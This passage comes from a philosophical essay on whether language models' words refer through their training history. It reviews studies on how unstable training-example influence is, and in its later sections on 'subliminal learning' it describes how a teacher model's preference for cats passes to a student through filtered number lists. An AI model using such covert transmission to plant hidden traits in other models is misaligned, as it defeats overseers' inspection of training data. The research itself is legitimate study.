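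Søgaard replies that someone who looks only at outside causes will miss the random start, which may decide whether a model relies on a misleading clue. That is a good objection to the sufficiency claim, as the Benny pair showed. It doesn't count against using history only to explain why "door" refers to doors.

### How much does one label matter?

Søgaard also cites evidence that the effect of a training example depends on the starting weights. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small image classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, or As from Bs. They measured a picture's influence by removing it, retraining the classifier from the same starting weights, and checking how much its loss on a test picture changed. They then compared these measurements across different starting weights.

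A picture's influence after one start was almost unrelated to its influence after another. The average correlation between starts was only 0.043 for digits and 0.008 for letters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Influence functions, which estimate the same thing without retraining, were no more stable, at 0.023 and 0.000. Five other methods gave correlations between 0.35 and 0.96, but the most stable of them were the worst at finding deliberately corrupted examples.

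In his 2025 paper, Søgaard gives the correlation as 2–4% and describes it as a result about language models, but the figures come from the digit classifiers. Both kinds of classifier were right 95% to 100% of the time, so the labels as a whole had a large and reliable effect, even though the effect of any one label was hard to predict. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard explain that this can happen when two training examples are very similar, because removing one may change almost nothing, while removing both changes the classifier a great deal.

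Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, describe the same instability, in which a training example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. They designed a measure of influence that allows for this randomness, and used it to find corrupted examples that changed the opinions an 8-billion-parameter language model expressed. So the influence of training examples on larger models can be detected, even if it varies from run to run.

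An annotator's mark might affect one classifier's ratings but not another's, so it is difficult to think of the causal link one label at a time. An externalist can instead appeal to the annotators as a group, as Putnam appealed to the people who can recognise elms rather than to any one of them.

### A liking for cats

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, a stranger way in which the effect of training data can depend on the learner. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. Nothing in this data mentions cats, but in some cases the student names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than it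 did before training.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. A made-up network shows why a shared start could matter. It has two internal numbers, *p* and *q*, which both start at 1. Its score for liking cats is *p*, and its random starting weights, which stay fixed, make it output 3*p* when someone asks for a number. Training the teacher to like cats raises *p* to 1.2, so its output rises from 3 to 3.6. A student with the same starting weights has to raise its own *p* to 1.2 to match, so its score for cats rises too. A student whose starting weights make it output 3*q* matches the teacher by raising *q*, and its score for cats stays at 1.

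*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues, for a similar reason, that the teacher and student must share a starting point. Both need the same internal structures connecting a preference with a pattern of numbers, and training on similar data does not by itself produce these shared structures.

More recent experiments contradict this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. In one family of small language models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student came from the same model, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When they started from different weights, it happened in 16% to 19% of runs, with median increases of 0.8 to 1.9 points. A shared start therefore made a large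 difference but is not necessary, since even the lower rates were above what chance would explain. When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, models with a shared start had no consistent advantage.

The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf. The student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when the question included the standard instructions used in training, but only 12.9% without them. The rate before training was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer in a small model after training all its weights.

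Students with different starting weights learned different things from the same numbers, which supports premise 3 of the Initialization Argument, even though they learned from another model's outputs rather than people's labels. The results also show that a causal influence need not carry meaning. The instruction to love cats affected which numbers the teacher produced, but "845" does not refer to cats in the teacher's lists or in anything the student writes.
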